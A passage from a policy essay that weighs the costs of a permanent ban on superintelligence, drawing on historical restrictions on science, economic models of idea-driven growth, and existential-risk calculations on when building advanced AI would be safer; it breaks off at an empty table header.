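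Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied this break using papers from 160 leading journals and lists of the world's university scientists. The share of citations going to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85 percent relative to research from home. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall disproportionately, so scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than refusing to cite it.

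Iaria and colleagues then compared fields within the same country. American biochemists had relied heavily on the best research from abroad, while American biologists had relied more on research from home. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent compared with the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the best foreign work also produced less Nobel-nominated research and fewer new concepts that later appeared in patents. The main result held after the researchers allowed for wartime changes in each field on each side, and when they left out chemists, many of whom had been developing weapons.

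The quality of the missing research mattered a great deal. Scientists who had relied on the top 1 percent of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3 percent. An AI research ban could therefore do a lot of harm even if it covered only a few methods, since those would tend to be the most useful ones. On the other hand, all countries would be missing the same new methods.

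Damage can spread much further when a state suppresses a basic science. In August 1948, the Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko announced, with Stalin's approval, that genetics was a false science. By a common estimate, about 3,000 biologists lost their jobs or went to prison during his long campaign. The damage reached plant breeding, medicine and biochemistry, all of which use genetics. Soviet farms were slow to adopt hybrid maize, which American farmers had been growing since the 1930s. Physicists kept a little genetics research going by giving geneticists jobs in nuclear research institutes.

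Lysenko also imposed a false theory, which the police enforced. Nobody proposes anything like that for AI, so Soviet genetics is a poor guide to how much harm a ban would do. It is more useful as evidence that neighbouring fields are harmed most when they depend on the restricted field for their basic ideas.

### What happened when governments relaxed the rules

| Restriction | Length | Neighbouring work affected | Afterwards |
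|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments (voluntary) | July 1974 to February 1975, with strict US guidelines from 1976 | Research on tumour viruses | The NIH eased its rules from 1979, and patients received engineered insulin from 1982 |
| Psychedelics | In Schedule I since the early 1970s | Neuroscience and psychiatry | Clinical research revived from the 1990s |
| US gain-of-function funding | October 2014 to December 2017, with a new pause from May 2025 | Vaccine and drug testing, later tuberculosis research | After 2017, officials reviewed risky proposals one by one |
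| US nuclear power (no formal ban) | About 30 years without new orders | Reactor engineering and neutron research | Two new reactors opened in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late |
| GM crops in the EU | No approvals from 1998 to 2004, strict rules since | Plant breeding and gene editing | Farmers grow only one GM crop, a maize, mostly in Spain |
| Civil supersonic flight over US land | From 1973, with an order to repeal the ban in June 2025 | Little known harm | Test aircraft have flown, but no new airliner |
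| Soviet genetics | 1948 to 1964 | Plant breeding, medicine and biochemistry | New institutes opened from 1966, with few experienced teachers |

Scientists recovered fastest from the recombinant DNA moratorium. In 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that moved genes between organisms, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Seven months later, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists replaced the pause with safety precautions that became stricter as the risk rose. The precautions were sometimes a nuisance. In 1978, a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a British military laboratory for strong enough containment, and the experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. But biologists had written most of the rules themselves, the pause covered only a few experiments,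 and nobody had to leave the field.

Lifting a restriction was not enough to restore a field whose specialists had moved on. The two reactors in Georgia cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because American companies had so little recent experience of building reactors. Soviet universities could legally teach genetics again after 1964, but most of the available teachers, like their new students, had missed 16 years of the subject. Molecular biology had developed elsewhere during those years, so Soviet biologists had to learn it while they rebuilt genetics.

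Psychedelic research has returned just as slowly. Johns Hopkins University began a research programme on psilocybin in 2004, according to *Psychedelic therapy without durable effects*, and clinical work on depression followed from 2010. In August 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected MDMA-assisted therapy for post-traumatic stress, seven years after granting it "breakthrough" status (*Psychedelics and FDA Approval*, Yale Journal on Regulation). Psychedelics were still awaiting approval in September 2026, according to Stone and Detrow (2026) in *Psychedelics get a hearing at FDA*. By then the government favoured them, and a federal report had told states to prepare for approvals, according to Angell (2026) in *States Should Start Planning Now For FDA Approval Of Psychedelics*. Researchers still have to show that the drugs work, despite this official support.

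Supersonic flight is weak evidence for either side. The 1973 US ban on civilian supersonic flight over land prevented sonic booms over towns, and it made supersonic airliners less attractive because they could fly at supersonic speed only over the sea. But Congress had already cancelled Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and Concorde used so much fuel that few airlines wanted it. Engineers continued supersonic research for fighter aircraft, and ordinary airliners kept improving. Restricting one use of a technology can leave its science almost unaffected if someone else keeps funding it.

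### Bans that did little collateral damage

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful ban of a widely used technology. Rich countries ended nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer, by 1996. People kept using refrigerators and spray cans because chemists found substitutes, and the treaty made exceptions for essential uses. One of the few measured side effects involved asthma inhalers. The United States banned CFC versions of the most common inhaler at the end of 2008, when the replacements were still under patent. Anupam Jena and colleagues found that insured patients' average payment rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25 just after the ban.

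The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers had even less to disrupt. It prohibits weapons designed to blind people permanently, but armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Eye surgeons, telephone companies and physicists could keep using lasers as before. Few armies had invested much in blinding weapons, so few people had a reason to resist the ban.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, defines what it bans by purpose. A country may keep dangerous germs for vaccines, diagnosis or other peaceful uses, in quantities that suit those uses. Microbiology flourished under the treaty. But it has no inspectors, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. The treaty placed little burden on legitimate research partly because it did so little to catch violators. Supporters of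 an AI ban therefore can't count on strict enforcement placing as little burden on research.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent for supporters of a ban, because it sends inspectors into ordinary chemical plants and the industry has continued to grow. But the treaty caused at least one public health problem. It lists saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, among its most tightly controlled substances, and countries had to give 30 days' notice before sending any abroad. Laboratories needed small samples quickly to test seafood and diagnose poisoning. The member states removed the notice period for tiny medical shipments in 1999, two years after the treaty took effect. Narrow errors like this are easy to correct when users and inspectors agree on what the substance is for.

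The bans that had little effect on other fields had narrow targets, and most of those fields did not need what was banned. CFC makers also had substitutes to sell. A ban on superintelligence itself would be similarly narrow, but enforcing it would require broader rules. Existing models and narrow AI tools could serve as substitutes, though less well over time.

The government of Tokugawa Japan licensed and registered guns but did not abolish them, and farmers kept large numbers to protect their crops from boar and deer. Historians such as David Howell have used this evidence to correct the popular story, made famous by Noel Perrin's 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*, that Japan's rulers abandoned firearms in the seventeenth century and returned to the sword for more than 200 years. Japanese gunmaking fell behind Europe's mainly because the country was at peace and nobody needed better weapons.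 The case is therefore not good evidence that a long ban can work, or that one causes general stagnation.

### How far these cases apply to AI

None of these restrictions covered a technology used in most sciences. The suppression of genetics under Lysenko came closest, since several other fields depended on genetics, but physicists and engineers hardly needed it. An AI ban would probably affect more fields than any of these restrictions did, although the harm in each might be small at first.

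The size of the total loss depends on two things:

loss to science = share of scientists who depend on the restricted work × average loss among them

American biochemists lost an average of 30 percent of their output after 1914. If a ban had the same effect on scientists who depend on new AI methods, science as a whole would lose 3 percent of its output if they were a tenth of all scientists, and 15 percent if they were half. Hao and colleagues found that the share of papers that use AI has risen steeply, so a ban in 2035 might do much more damage than one in 2025. The 30 percent figure could be too high or too low for AI, because biochemists lost access to new research in their own field, whereas most scientists only borrow methods from AI.

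Few of the restrictions were global, so scientists could often work around them. American stem-cell researchers turned to private donors and foreign partners, and their field recovered while the policy was still in force. MIRI's draft treaty would block both options for banned AI research, because it would apply to every funder and aim to include every country. Scher and colleagues describe its research limits as narrowly targeted, but the stem-cell rules were narrow too, and American output still fell by more than half. Two of the three quantitative studies estimate losses relative to another country or field. Some of the missing work may have moved there, in which case the world lost less than estimated.

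The famous bans are not a random sample, because people remember those that ended in disaster or triumph and forget the many that changed little. Economists choose to study restrictions that began suddenly and left good records, which are usually the ones scientists noticed. Bans on technologies that would have failed anyway also make bans look harmless. If supersonic airliners would have lost money anyway, banning them did little harm, but AI is already attracting enormous investment.

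Perhaps the largest difference between these restrictions and a permanent ban is how long they lasted. The well-measured ones lasted 5 to 12 years, and the longest in the table lasted about 50. Science as a whole kept advancing during them, even where one field nearly stopped. Advocates of a halt can fairly cite this as evidence that a pause of ten or twenty years would not stall civilization. It is much weaker evidence about a permanent ban, because researchers who lost five or ten years usually had the chance to catch up.

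## Economic growth over a century without further AI

The economic cost of a permanent ban depends on how well growth could continue without better AI. Growth in the richest countries may slow in any case. Over the past century they have needed more and more research to keep growing at the same rate, and they may run short of researchers.

### Why growth depends on research

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) explains this with an insight that won Paul Romer a Nobel Prize, that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once. Each person's income therefore depends on the world's total stock of ideas, which grows faster when more people are looking for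 new ones.

Economists often write this as:

growth rate of A = θ × S × A^(−β)

Here A is productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. S is research effort, roughly the number of researchers, and θ is how effective each of them is. β is how quickly ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If β were zero, a constant number of researchers could keep productivity growing at the same rate forever. If β is 3, the world needs eight times as many researchers (2^3 = 8) to keep productivity growing at the same rate each time it doubles.

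### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided productivity growth by research effort, which they estimated from research spending and the wages of highly educated workers. American research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had fallen somewhat, so growth per unit of research had fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth steady.

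"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research productivity had fallen in most of the fields it examined. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip had come to take 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In cancer research, productivity rose in the decade before 1985 and then fell. The United States gained more than eight years of life per 100,000 people for each clinical trial published in 1985, but just over one for each trial published in 2006.

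The figures for the whole economy also show a steep decline, and they already include any new industries that might make up for slowing older ones, as electricity did after steam.

Estimates of β for the whole economy range from about 2.5 to 3.4, with the highest from the 2017 draft. The *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (2019) gives 2.5 and 2.6, using two other ways of adjusting research spending for wages. β is only 0.2 for chips, but between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn. A ban on better AI chips would thus restrict one of the fields where extra research has continued to yield the most.

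Other economists accept the figures but dispute the explanation. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched American firms' patents to census records from 1977 to 2021. Both patents and breakthrough patents per dollar of research rose over this period. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10 percent could expect about 2.6 percent more patents. By the mid-2010s, it could expect 4.8 percent more. Patents also remained as strongly correlated with productivity growth as before. Something other than a shortage of ideas was holding firms back, perhaps regulation, weaker competition, or less benefit from one another's discoveries.

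Many ideas never become patents, so Fort and colleagues have not settled the question. But if they are right, better policy might restore some growth without AI, and growth projections based on a high β are too low.

The short essay *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* argues that hunter-gatherers would have had the fastest growth in history if growth depended only on how hard ideas are to find. Growth has sped up over the long run because people have also become better at finding ideas and have put more effort into it. But much of the extra effort came from population growth, which may soon stop. AI is also the newest way to get better at finding ideas, and a ban would stop most of its improvement.

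### A century of constant research effort

Suppose research effort and the effectiveness of researchers both stay constant from now on. A^β then rises by the same amount every year, which gives:

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

Here g is the growth rate at the start and t is the number of years. Jones puts American productivity growth since the 1950s at about 1.3 percent a year. With β at 3.1, the sum for 100 years is:

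- 1 + 3.1 × 0.013 × 100 = 5.03
- 5.03^(1/3.1) ≈ 1.7

After a century, productivity would be about 1.7 times today's level, compared with 3.7 times if growth had continued at 1.3 percent a year. The growth rate would halve in the first 25 years and fall to about 0.26 percent by year 100.

The table applies the same equation to other paths for research effort. Each figure is a multiple of today's productivity.

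| Research effort | After 20 years | After 100 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows about 4% a year | 1.30 | 3.7 | 49 |
| Rises sevenfold over a century, then stays constant | 1.25 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Stays constant | 1.21 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 1.19 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The four paths are far apart after a century but still close together after 20 years, so a conditional halt of 20 years would reduce economic growth only slightly, even if AI were the only way to keep research effort growing.

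Human researchers alone could hardly follow the first path. The world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, and that number would have to grow 4 percent a year, reaching about 500 million after a century and more than a trillion after three centuries. Attributing the whole gap between 49 and 2.3 to a ban therefore assumes that AI would have filled those jobs.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that research effort stops growing, and less on the exact value of β. If β is 2.5 instead of 3.1, productivity after 100 years is 1.8 times today's level, and if β is 3.4, it is 1.6 times. The starting rate of 1.3 percent a year may be a little high, since Jones attributes 0.3 percentage points of it to better use of talent as employers discriminated less against women and Black Americans. If ideas alone contributed 1 percent a year, productivity would reach 1.6 times today's level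 in a century of constant research effort.

Growth in research effort may slow. The number of American researchers grew by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 but only 2.1 percent a year from then until 2018. Of the 2 percent yearly growth in American incomes since 1950, Jones attributes 0.5 percentage points to longer schooling, 0.2 to a larger share of people in work, 0.7 to a larger share doing research, 0.3 to the better use of talent and only 0.3 to population growth. People can't spend their whole lives in school, and they can't all become researchers. Once every source except population growth levels off, incomes would grow by about 0.3 percent a year.

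That limit may still be a long way off. Only one or two people in a thousand do research, and women were less than 12 percent of American inventors in 2016. Jones thinks the number of researchers could rise three- to sevenfold as China, India and other countries develop. A sevenfold rise, shown in the second row of the table, would preserve a good part of the century's growth, and governments could pursue it under a ban.

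### When the population shrinks

The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then slowly fall. Women in most rich countries, and in China, already have fewer than two children on average, which is too few to keep a population constant without immigration.

*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) models what happens if the decline never stops. If the number of researchers shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, all future research adds up to a finite amount. Living standards therefore approach a ceiling, an outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet". If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year and productivity growth starts at 1 percent, the ceiling is about 60 to 90 percent above today's income. With a constant population, growth keeps slowing but living standards have no ceiling.

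A fall in births need not last for centuries. Jones mentions that groups with large families could make up a growing share of the population, which might eventually raise the average birth rate again. Nobody can forecast fertility in 2300, but governments have so far found it hard to raise birth rates. A more recent model, in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), reaches the same basic conclusion about their other options: higher saving or a larger share of people in research makes a country richer, but only population growth keeps it growing in the long run. The model also allows for cycles, in which research dries up after a burst of discovery and later recovers.

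### AI as a supply of researchers

If AI systems can do research, the supply of researchers no longer depends on births. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that the gains from automated research might far outweigh the growing difficulty of making discoveries, unless AI progress stops before the systems become useful research assistants. OpenAI's agents were already completing many short research tasks unaided in late 2026, so a ban now would leave the world with some automated help.

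Under MIRI's limits on chips and algorithms, however, the number of automated researchers might grow quickly while laboratories adopted existing models, but only slowly after that. A fixed number of automated researchers cannot sustain exponential growth any more than a fixed number of people can. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that making AI more efficient has the same effect as population growth, because the same computers can then run more automated researchers.

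Suppose existing models permanently doubled the world's effective research effort. Productivity growth would initially jump to 2.6 percent. After a century, productivity would be 2.0 times today's level instead of 1.7, but growth would have fallen to 0.29 percent, barely above the 0.26 percent expected without the models. A tenfold increase in research effort would raise productivity 3.3-fold over the century, which is most of what steady growth would bring. The quality of the models that exist when a ban begins could therefore matter a great deal, if governments let scientists keep using them.

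AI would not certainly prevent a slowdown even without a ban. Jones's 2022 slides on *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* give a formula for long-run growth when machines do some of the research:

long-run growth = n ÷ (β − α)

Here n is population growth and α is the share of research tasks that machines do. With β at 3, automating every research task would raise growth only from n/3 to n/2, because the economy would still need people to make everything else, including the machines. With a constant population, long-run growth would be zero in both cases. For AI to sustain fast growth, it would have to automate much of the rest of the economy too, or computing would have to keep getting cheaper much faster than other goods. Computing prices have fallen that way for decades, which is one reason to take the optimists seriously. But Jones notes that computers and the web have already automated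 a lot of research work, and growth has still slowed.

Automation might even slow research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) presents a model in which AI makes it easier to combine ideas from different fields but also changes how researchers compete, leading them to combine ideas that are closer together. In the model, knowledge grows more slowly beyond a certain level of automation. This is only a simulation, but it fits Hao and colleagues' finding that papers using AI cover a slightly narrower range of topics.

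### How much growth a ban would remove

Most published estimates of AI's effect on growth cover only about the next ten years. In one of the lowest, from 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that companies could profitably use AI for tasks worth about 4.6 percent of the economy within a decade, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14 percent. Multiplying the two gives a total productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.1 percent a year. Acemoglu based this on the AI of the time, which could do much less than today's models.

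Estimates from 2025 are higher but still far apart. In September, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected that AI would raise American GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075. The boost to annual growth would peak in the early 2030s and then almost disappear. In November, Anthropic estimated from 100,000 conversations with Claude that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for a decade, or about 20 percent in total. This estimate is probably too high because it leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work.

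The highest of these estimates is about 30 times the lowest, but all three are mainly about companies adopting AI that already existed or nearly did. A ban on training would leave most of that gain in place. Adoption can also be slow. American factories took about 40 years after the first power stations opened to reorganise around electric motors and get the full benefit. A ban would remove the further gains from each new generation of models, which none of these estimates really covers.

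Some AI executives expect those further gains to bring a century of progress in a few years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan disagree in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to transform society and keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and that this will limit the pace of the transformation. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a widening gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI spreads through safety-critical fields decades after its invention.

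If institutions set the pace of growth, a ban would slow it only a little in the first decades, because hospitals and companies would still be learning to use the models they had. Kapoor and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. They accept that slowing down can give people more time, but they object to making the status quo the goal and would rather reform the trials. Their argument also applies much better to a twenty-year halt than to a permanent ban, since institutions would have plenty of time to adapt over a century. By then, the lack of better models might well be the main constraint.

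Over a century, a ban could therefore cost people almost nothing or most of the income they would otherwise have had. As a middle case, suppose new AI would have kept productivity growing at 1.3 percent a year, and that under a ban existing models double research effort once. Productivity after 100 years would then be 2.0 times today's level instead of 3.7, a loss of about 45 percent. If new AI would have raised growth to 3 percent a year, the loss would be about 90 percent. If it would have added nothing to what existing models can do, there would be no loss.

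### The case for muddling along

Even if average income ended up 45 percent lower than it might have been, it would still be double today's. People would be richer than their grandparents, and they might not miss products that nobody had invented. Poorer countries could also grow quickly for decades by adopting ideas that rich countries already use. The world's average income is less than a third of the American level, so catching up would more than triple it without any new discoveries.

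Nuclear power is the usual example of a society giving up a promising technology and still growing richer. In the 1970s, many experts expected reactors to supply most of the world's electricity. American utilities then stopped ordering them for about 30 years. The harms included air pollution from the coal that utilities burned instead. But American income per person roughly doubled between the late 1970s and the early 2020s, because engineers and investors turned to other industries.

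The comparison probably understates the economic harm of a ban on AI. Utilities could replace reactors with other power stations, and physicists who left the nuclear industry could work on something else. In the idea equation, the country kept its research effort but lost one use for it. A permanent ban on better AI would limit research effort in every field, when the supply of human researchers may soon level off. Still, the example is good evidence against the view that prosperity depends on pursuing every important technology.

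Continuing without further AI looks much less comfortable over three centuries than over one. With constant research effort, productivity would be 2.3 times today's level and growing by 0.1 percent a year, too slowly for people to notice much improvement in their lifetimes. If the population shrank by 1 percent a year from now on, only about 400 million people would remain, roughly as many as in the late Middle Ages. They would be about 1.7 times as productive as people are today, with almost no further progress to come.

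The idea equation leaves no room for decline because it assumes that nobody ever forgets anything, but small societies have sometimes lost knowledge. Jones cites evidence that the people of Tasmania lost some of their technology over several thousand years of isolation, though Michael Kremer, the economist who collected it, thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole. Books and computers make forgetting less likely now, but some skills survive only while people practise them, as American reactor builders found after their long gap. A world that stagnated for centuries would end in ruin only if something else went wrong, such as a disaster it was too poor to withstand or a political breakdown.

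## Whether stagnation makes civilization more fragile

Every year there is some chance of a nuclear war or an engineered plague so bad that civilization never recovers. A permanent ban on superintelligence would give up whatever protection advanced AI could have offered against these dangers, but it would also avoid the danger of building superintelligence.

The first danger is a state risk and the second is mainly a transition risk. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote of "step risks" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk of h per year adds up over t years to:

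total risk = 1 − (1 − h)^t

If the chance of ruin is 0.1 percent a year, the cumulative chance is 1 percent after ten years, 10 percent after about 105 years and 26 percent after 300. Suppose superintelligence carried a one-time 10 percent chance of ruin and, if it went well, removed every other danger. A ban would then be safer over the next 50 years, but building superintelligence would be safer over any period longer than about 105 years.

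The 0.1 percent figure is a convention. The economist Nicholas Stern assumed it in his 2007 review of climate policy to allow for the chance that future generations would not exist.

### Why standing still is not safe

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor who used to work at OpenAI, argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that slowing technology can backfire. They object that earlier studies treated a world without new technology as perfectly safe. If any dangerous technology already exists, they argue, progress can lower the total risk by bringing solutions sooner and by making societies rich enough to pay for safety. They conclude that the safest rate of progress is typically above zero and may well be high.

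The December 2024 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* works through the mathematics. It starts with a yearly risk that depends only on the current level of technology. The chance that civilization survives is then:

survival = e^(−X)

Here X is the sum of the yearly risks over all future time. If technology stops advancing, the yearly risk never changes, so X grows without limit and the chance of survival falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might then be lower than today's, but people would live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again. If such disasters happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in war.

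Suppose the world is in a dangerous stage, with a risk of 0.1 percent a year, and needs 100 years at the present pace to reach safety. Its chance of getting through depends on its speed:

- at twice the pace, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance is 95 percent
- at the present pace, it lasts 100 years and the chance is 90 percent
- at half the pace, it lasts 200 years and the chance is 82 percent
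- if progress stops, the stage never ends

Speed helps only if a safer stage lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect one because safety is a luxury. A poor society gains a lot from extra consumption and accepts dangerous technology to get it. A rich society gains less from buying more and has more to lose, so it gives up a larger share of its income for safety. The yearly risk therefore rises at first and later falls, in what they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar claim about pollution. In their model:

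consumption = A × x

yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people do not sacrifice for safety. α measures how steeply technology raises the risk, and β measures how steeply sacrifices lower it. If β is larger than α, a society can reduce the risk by holding its consumption steady and spending everything it gains from new technology on safety.

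People must also want to do this strongly enough. In the model, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and civilization has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they consider a central estimate. In their simulation, the yearly risk is about 0.1 percent today, peaks in about 25 years and then declines. Civilization has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely.

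A short delay has little effect in this simulation. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, halting all technological progress for ten years at today's risk would lower that chance by about 0.65 points. A halt would therefore improve the odds of survival if it cut the danger from superintelligence by more than one percentage point, even if it stopped all other progress.

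A permanent ban leads to much worse outcomes in the model, even if it only slows progress. Societies in the simulation begin to spend money on safety when they are about 65 percent richer than today. That takes 25 years at 2 percent growth, but about 90 years if research effort stays constant, as in the projections of the previous section. With the simulation's parameters, survival is possible only if technology eventually grows faster than the fifth power of time. Constant research effort makes productivity grow roughly as the cube root of time, so the yearly risk would barely fall and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

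The same economics can support more caution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) accepts that growing richer sooner may mean fewer dangerous years. But it argues that if societies value safety more as they get richer, people today should take seriously the view that safety deserves more weight than faster growth.

### When faster progress adds danger

Some risks come from developing a technology rather than from having it. A laboratory accident with a new virus is one example, and training the first superintelligence would be another. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that if the danger lies entirely in such experiments, stopping them completely is safest.

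Short of a complete stop, the effect of the pace of experiments on total danger depends on how yearly danger grows with that pace. Suppose doubling the pace multiplies the yearly danger by 2^ζ. Any given set of experiments also takes half as long, so the total danger is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). Speed therefore makes no difference if ζ is 1, while doubling the pace doubles the total danger if ζ is 2. A race between AI companies could plausibly have a high ζ, because each company would have less time to learn from one system's failures before building the next.

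Sensible policy can make faster progress safer. Once a society has started paying for safety, faster progress still lowers the total danger for any ζ below 5, given the simulation's values for β and γ. But the threshold of 5 assumes that one safety measure can cover many experiments, as sewage monitoring for new viruses does. It would be too optimistic for precautions that each laboratory has to take separately.

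The 2025 version considers both kinds of risk together. If danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, there is a limit to how fast the world should experiment, but the safest pace is still above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. *Strategy* (2026), a commentary in the business newsletter 2PM, takes this to mean that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." That goes too far, because the safest pace could still be slower than today's, and a world that banned superintelligence would still make progress in other fields.

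The mathematical result also rests on the assumption that all technology speeds up or slows down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that the result can reverse if some technologies move ahead of others. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, so civilization may survive if other technology advances slowly, but catastrophe becomes certain if it advances quickly. They suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering viruses might lower the risk more than changing the speed of all research.

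A ban on superintelligence is an attempt to hold back one technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner advise supporting safety measures only when they are well targeted and slow general progress only a little. A ban that affected only superintelligence could pass that test. One that also held back chips, general research methods and much of science probably could not, unless the danger it prevented was large.

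### Would growth end the danger?

Wealth lowers risk in the model because a planner chooses the best policy for society, but real governments compete. In a 2019 forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology however rich they become. The Cold War supports his objection, since the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads while their people were getting richer. The world's stockpile has fallen by more than 80 percent from its peak in the 1980s, but mainly because the two countries' relations changed.

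*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes another way the curve could fail. If people hand decisions to a powerful AI system whose values are fixed before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk, the system may underestimate the danger and do nothing about it. On this view, superintelligence could remove the political choice that was supposed to make a rich world safe.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve is the best argument that today's dangers are temporary, according to a summary of his work, but he is not persuaded. An early version of the model made risk depend on consumption, whereas the worst dangers probably come from technology. People could consume less and still be unable to stop a terrorist with an engineered virus. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 draft answers his objection because it makes risk depend directly on technology. The draft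 still assumes that spending enough on safety will work.

Aschenbrenner himself raised a similar doubt in his original 2020 paper, where he allowed that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk rose steeply with the size of the economy and research became much less productive.

If growth never ends the danger, surviving any one threat is worth less. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that high risk greatly reduces the value of preventing a catastrophe, because another is likely to follow. For example, if the yearly risk stayed at 0.1 percent forever, civilization would last another 1,000 years on average. Avoiding a 10 percent risk today would then add about 100 years on average, rather than millions. This weakens both the case for banning superintelligence and the case for building it.

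Even if safety lies ahead, the world may have to pass through a much more dangerous period to reach it. A comment on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that the argument for speed fails if the risk in that period is high enough, and names superintelligence as the likely source of that risk. Five years at a 10 percent yearly risk of ruin add up to a 41 percent chance, which would take more than 500 years to reach at 0.1 percent a year. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* seems right that standing still carries its own dangers, but they could be greater or smaller than the dangers of moving ahead.

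### How much of the yearly risk could AI remove?

The 105-year calculation assumed that superintelligence would remove all the yearly risk. Only the part it would actually remove, and that nothing permitted under a ban could remove instead, counts in favour of building it. If p is the one-time risk from superintelligence, h the yearly risk and f the share of h that superintelligence would remove, building it becomes the safer choice after:

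years = −ln(1 − p) ÷ (f × h)

The table gives the result for a yearly risk of 0.1 percent.

| Share of yearly risk removed | Years if AI risk is 1% | Years if AI risk is 10% | Years if AI risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 105 | 690 |
| Half | 20 | 210 | 1,390 |
| A fifth | 50 | 530 | 3,470 |
| A tenth | 100 | 1,050 | 6,930 |

People who think superintelligence could end civilization should probably have a fairly high estimate of the share of risk that only superintelligence could remove, since anything that powerful could presumably prevent many disasters if it were on humanity's side. But it would not necessarily stop a nuclear war between governments that ignored its advice. Narrow AI, vaccines and better diplomacy could also remove some of the risk during a ban, which lowers that share.

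Natural dangers add almost nothing to this calculation. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, and Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this record in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to estimate limits on the yearly risk of natural extinction. They conclude that the risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, because at that rate humans would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving so long. They think it is probably also below 1 in 87,000, a rate that would have given humans about a 10 percent chance. Counting the whole genus *Homo*, which has survived for much longer, they find that the risk is likely below 1 in 870,000.

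At 1 in 870,000 a year, natural risk would take about 92,000 years to add up to 10 percent. The asteroid strikes Kaplan mentions are a real danger, but they are therefore a poor reason to hurry towards superintelligence. The argument for hurrying depends almost entirely on dangers that people have created, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, which are far too recent to have a comparable record.

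Estimates of those dangers are mostly informed guesses. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from AI itself. An existential catastrophe means extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. If superintelligence ended the danger from engineered pandemics and changed nothing else, it would take about 310 years at Ord's rates to make up for a 10 percent AI risk.

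Building at once and never building are not the only choices. Suppose safety research reduces the risk from superintelligence by a steady proportion each year, while nothing else reduces the background risk. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if developers wait until:

remaining AI risk = h ÷ (h + r)

Here h is the yearly risk that superintelligence would remove, and r is the rate at which research lowers the AI risk. The table starts from an AI risk of 10 percent.

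| Yearly risk AI would remove | Yearly cut in AI risk from research | Best wait | AI risk when developers build it |
|---|---|---|---|
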